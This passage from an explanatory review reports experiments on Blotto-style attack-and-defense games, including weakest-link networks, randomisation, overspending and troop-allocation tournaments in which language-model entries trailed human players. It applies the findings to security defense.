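| Lottery | 37.5% | 36% |

The match is limited evidence that people play the predicted strategies, because many strategies give the same average. If the stronger player randomises as predicted, the weaker one wins 30% of the boxes on average with any division that puts no more than 50 tokens in a box.

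Under the lottery rule, the weaker player should put 15 tokens in every box and the stronger player 25. Even in the last five rounds, only 37% of the weaker players' choices and 43% of the stronger players' choices matched these amounts. But mistakes lose few boxes under this rule. Against an opponent who divides evenly, a weaker player who puts 10 tokens in half of the boxes and 20 in the others wins 36.5% of them on average, compared with 37.5% for putting 15 in each.

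Casella, Laslier and Macé (2017) found something similar in a game where a majority and a minority of voters each spread a fixed number of votes over several issues. The minority won as often as predicted, although its members departed from their equilibrium strategies. Casella and colleagues think this was because the players understood that a minority must concentrate its votes unpredictably, and exactly how they did so mattered less.

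### Attackers who need only one success

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, tested the game in which the attacker needs to take only one target. They had 96 Purdue students play both roles with four targets. The defender's prize for saving all four was 200 tokens, and the attacker's prize for taking at least one was 40 in half of the rounds and 80 in the others. Some students played under winner-take-all and the rest under the lottery rule. The table gives the predictions in brackets:

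| Contest rule | Attacker's prize | Attacker struck at most one target | Defender covered all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 40 | 89% (100%) | 87% (100%) |
| Winner-take-all | 80 | 81% (100%) | 62% (62.5%) |
| Lottery | 40 | 54% (0%) | 92% (100%) |
| Lottery | 80 | 51% (0%) | 84% (83%) |

Defenders covered close to the predicted number of targets under both rules. Attackers came close to the predictions only under winner-take-all. Under the lottery rule, the model predicts that they will attack all four targets in every round, but they did so in only 24% of rounds with the smaller prize and 32% with the larger one.

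Kovenock and colleagues suggest that attackers followed a rule of thumb: if you need only one target, concentrate on one. This happens to be right under winner-take-all, so the good match between behaviour and prediction there doesn't show that the students had worked out the equilibrium. If attackers use this heuristic, a modeller also can't infer the contest rule from seeing them concentrate their forces.

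It isn't clear how much the rule of thumb reduced attackers' earnings. Among attackers who spent no more than twice the predicted amount, those who struck a single target for the smaller prize earned 3.8 tokens on average, compared with 6.7 for those who struck all four. When Kovenock and colleagues included attackers who spent more, the gap almost disappeared (2.8 against 3.1), because many of these heavier spenders had struck all four targets.

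### Do players randomise enough?

Chowdhury and colleagues gave half of their students a randomly chosen opponent in each round and the other half the same opponent throughout. The table shows how often players under winner-take-all put exactly the same amount in a box as in the round before. The last column is what independent draws from Roberson's distributions would produce:

| | Changing opponents | Same opponent | Independent draws |
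|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger player | 52% | 18% | About 1% |
| Weaker player | 36% | 24% | About 16% |

(The weaker player's figure in the last column is higher because this player should often leave the same box empty twice in a row.)

Students with changing opponents also tended to send more tokens to a box they had just won, which Chowdhury and colleagues call the "hot box" effect. Students who faced the same opponent every time did not show this effect.

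Students whose opponents changed did not earn less by repeating their allocations, since a new opponent could not know their earlier choices. The highest-earning stronger player in this group left 77 of a possible 112 allocations unchanged. Against a fixed opponent, players who varied their allocations earned more, up to a point. Guarding the same posts every time may therefore work against a series of unconnected burglars, but not against a gang that returns or sells what it has learned.

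Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026), in *Bounded Reasoning*, found a related habit in a computer security game. They recruited 83 online workers with jobs in software and IT services to defend a simulated six-node cloud network, and 80 finished. In each of 40 rounds, the worker protected one node while a program that learned from its own results attacked one. The workers were more likely to protect the same node again after a success than after a failure. A defender who drew a node independently each round would show no such difference.

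This habit probably did little harm at first, because the program acted at random about two thirds of the time in the first ten rounds. In the last ten, it did so only 8% of the time.

Half of the workers also saw forecasts based on a model of the attacker, but these did not reliably improve their defence. With only 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### Do players overspend?

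The students with 200 and 120 tokens couldn't overspend, because they had to use their whole budgets. In the weakest-link experiment, unspent tokens kept their value, and average spending was above the prediction in every case:

| Contest rule | Attacker's prize | Attacker's tokens per target, predicted | Actual | Defender's tokens per target, predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 40 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 20.0 | 24.4 |
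| Winner-take-all | 80 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 15.6 | 15.8 |
| Lottery | 40 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 16.1 | 19.4 |
| Lottery | 80 | 5.3 | 7.8 | 13.1 | 19.3 |

Spending exceeded predictions by 1% to 47%, with the largest excess under the lottery rule. Under winner-take-all, attackers with the smaller prize were predicted to break even but lost 4.5 tokens a round. They stayed away 28% of the time, slightly more than the predicted 20%, so the extra spending came from larger attacks, which averaged about 24 tokens instead of the predicted 20.

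Players have also overspent in other experiments where they pay for the resources they use. Economists' explanations include mistakes, misjudged probabilities and the pleasure of winning. If a gang enjoys breaking in or gains status from it, a defender who counts only the money at stake may prepare for smaller attacks than it faces.

The predictions were more accurate about direction than about amounts. The model predicted that doubling the attacker's prize under winner-take-all would raise the chance of a successful attack from 40% to 69%, and the observed chance rose from 33% to 68%.

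### How do people choose a division?

In *Multi-dimensional iterative reasoning in action*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) studied people who played only once. The players, 4,605 students in 25 countries and 1,928 readers of an Israeli business newspaper, each divided 120 troops among six battlefields. Each player's allocation competed against all the others in the same tournament, and both sides lost a tied battlefield.

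There are about 250 million ways to divide the troops, too many to compare. Arad and Rubinstein argue that people instead decide on a few features of a division separately, such as how many battlefields to reinforce. A player who expects most people to send 20 troops to each battlefield can give up one and send 24 to each of the other five. Someone who expects that response can give up two and send 30 to each of the other four. Players think about the last digit of the number of troops they send in a similar way, choosing 31 to beat people who choose 30.

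About 11% of players sent 20 troops to each of the six battlefields, and they won an average of 2.3 battlefields among the students and 2.1 among the readers. Players who reinforced four battlefields won about 3.1. The same division of troops, 2, 31, 31, 31, 23 and 2, won both tournaments. It won 3.8 battlefields on average, partly because the two troops at each end took battlefields that other players had left empty or nearly empty.

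If an opponent randomises properly, an even split does as well as any other division with no more than 40 troops on any battlefield. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024) also found that the game has a very large set of equilibria, so a single division can't show that a player departed from equilibrium. The scores are better evidence, because all the divisions that people use should score the same in equilibrium. In the tournaments, scores ranged from about 1 to 3.8.

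Players also sent fewer troops to the two end battlefields, even though all the battlefields were identical. In *Behavioral Game Theory on Online Social Networks*, Kohli, Bachrach and colleagues found the same bias in a Facebook game. Each player divided 100 troops among five battlefields, and whoever won the most battlefields won the game. In 1,883 games between 685 players, players sent an average of 22 troops to the middle battlefield and about 18 to each end.

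Kohli and colleagues compared these choices with a theory that predicts an even spread from 0 to 40 troops at each battlefield. But that theory is for players who want to win as many battlefields as possible, while the Facebook players needed to win only three. Players often put 33 troops, about a third of their budget, on a battlefield, which fits this aim well. They were also less likely to split their troops evenly against friends than against hidden opponents. However, players chose which kind of game to play, so those who played friends may have differed from those who played hidden opponents.

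In autumn 2025, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (*Not Yet*, 2026) ran tournaments in which about 205 people each divided 100 campaign trips among nine states, and the candidate with more states won. Over half of the entrants concentrated on exactly five states, the smallest majority. The most successful of these entrants usually sent a few trips to the other four as well. The winner of the first tournament sent 4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5 and 13 trips to the nine states and scored 81% of the available points.

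Dagaev and colleagues then added entries from language models to two more tournaments. People hardly changed their strategies, although their opponents had changed, and people took all the top ten places in both tournaments. Many of the models' entries divided resources almost evenly. The strongest models entered, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, date from 2025, so newer ones may do much better.

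A battlefield's label or value can also distort choices. *Focality and Asymmetry in Multi-battle Contests* reports that players under the lottery rule sent too much to battlefields that stood out for either reason. But favouring a valuable target can also be part of equilibrium play. In *Majoritarian Blotto contests with asymmetric battlefields*, players needed a majority of the total value, and the equilibrium gives the largest battlefield more than its proportional share. Players also gave it more than that share when the values were most unequal.

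### What if the opponent doesn't play the equilibrium?

In a constant-sum game, a maxmin strategy keeps its guarantee even against an opponent who makes mistakes, but another strategy may do better if the opponent is predictable.

Ties make Arad and Rubinstein's game slightly different from a constant-sum game, but a player can still guarantee an average of at least 2.93 of the six battlefields against any opponent. To do this, the player arranges the battlefields in three pairs and splits 40 troops at random within each pair. The tournament winners did much better by predicting what most people would do, but they had no such guarantee. An opponent who knew the winning division could take five of the six battlefields by sending 3, 32, 32, 26, 24 and 3 troops.

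Sometimes a defender loses little by using the equilibrium strategy instead of tailoring its play to a particular attacker. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) computed strategies for a game in which the attacker hides which asset it wants. The defender's equilibrium strategy limits the expected loss to 16.68. Against an attacker who always goes straight for the likelier asset, the best reply lowers the expected loss only to 16. A defender using the equilibrium strategy also gains from some attacker mistakes without adjusting. For example, its expected loss falls to 8.32 against an attacker who moves at random.

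If the game is not constant-sum, an equilibrium strategy may guarantee much less than it earns in equilibrium. In the weakest-link experiment with the smaller prize and the winner-take-all rule, a defender who plays the equilibrium expects to keep 40 tokens. If the attacker always sends 40 tokens to one target, the attack always succeeds and the defender loses 80 tokens on average. The attacker still breaks even, so it has no reason to stop. Putting 40 tokens on every target would avoid this loss and still leave the defender with 40.

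### Can students stand in for criminals and security staff?

The Purdue students earned about $25 each, and the Facebook players earned nothing. Kohli and colleagues cite a survey of psychology studies in which 96% of the participants came from Western industrialised countries, home to only 12% of the world's population. Online recruitment reaches more people but is also biased. Dagaev and colleagues advertised on YouTube and their own social media, and 80% of their entrants were men, with a median age of 23.

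Players in the laboratory also know the rules and both budgets, and usually see the result of every round. A company rarely knows a gang's budget and may not discover a break-in for months. But a phisher who has opened thousands of sites has had far more practice than a student with 15 rounds. Professionals could therefore play better or worse than the students. The broad patterns, such as weaker players concentrating their forces, seem more likely to hold outside the laboratory than the exact percentages.

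Aref and colleagues' participants were closer to security staff, but they worked in software and IT generally and played for roughly an hour or less through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. The researchers don't claim that the game represents a real security operations centre.

Field data come from real attackers but rarely show how those attackers divided their resources. Records of phishing sites, for example, show how long sites lasted but not how much effort went into each. Kovenock and colleagues mention that periods of intense terrorism are fairly rare, and suggest that terrorists, like the attackers in their experiment, may need only one success. Researchers usually attribute the rarity to terrorists' limited resources. Both explanations predict few attacks, so counting attacks can't distinguish between them without evidence of what resources the terrorists had.

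Most experiments also have far fewer battlefields than a large organisation has systems to protect. In *Distributing fixed resources over many items. An experimental interface*, Casella and Compte (2026) developed a way to study larger games. Participants draw a curve to show how they would divide their resources, and the program keeps the total within the budget. Casella and Compte have applied this method to a Blotto game with more than 200 items.
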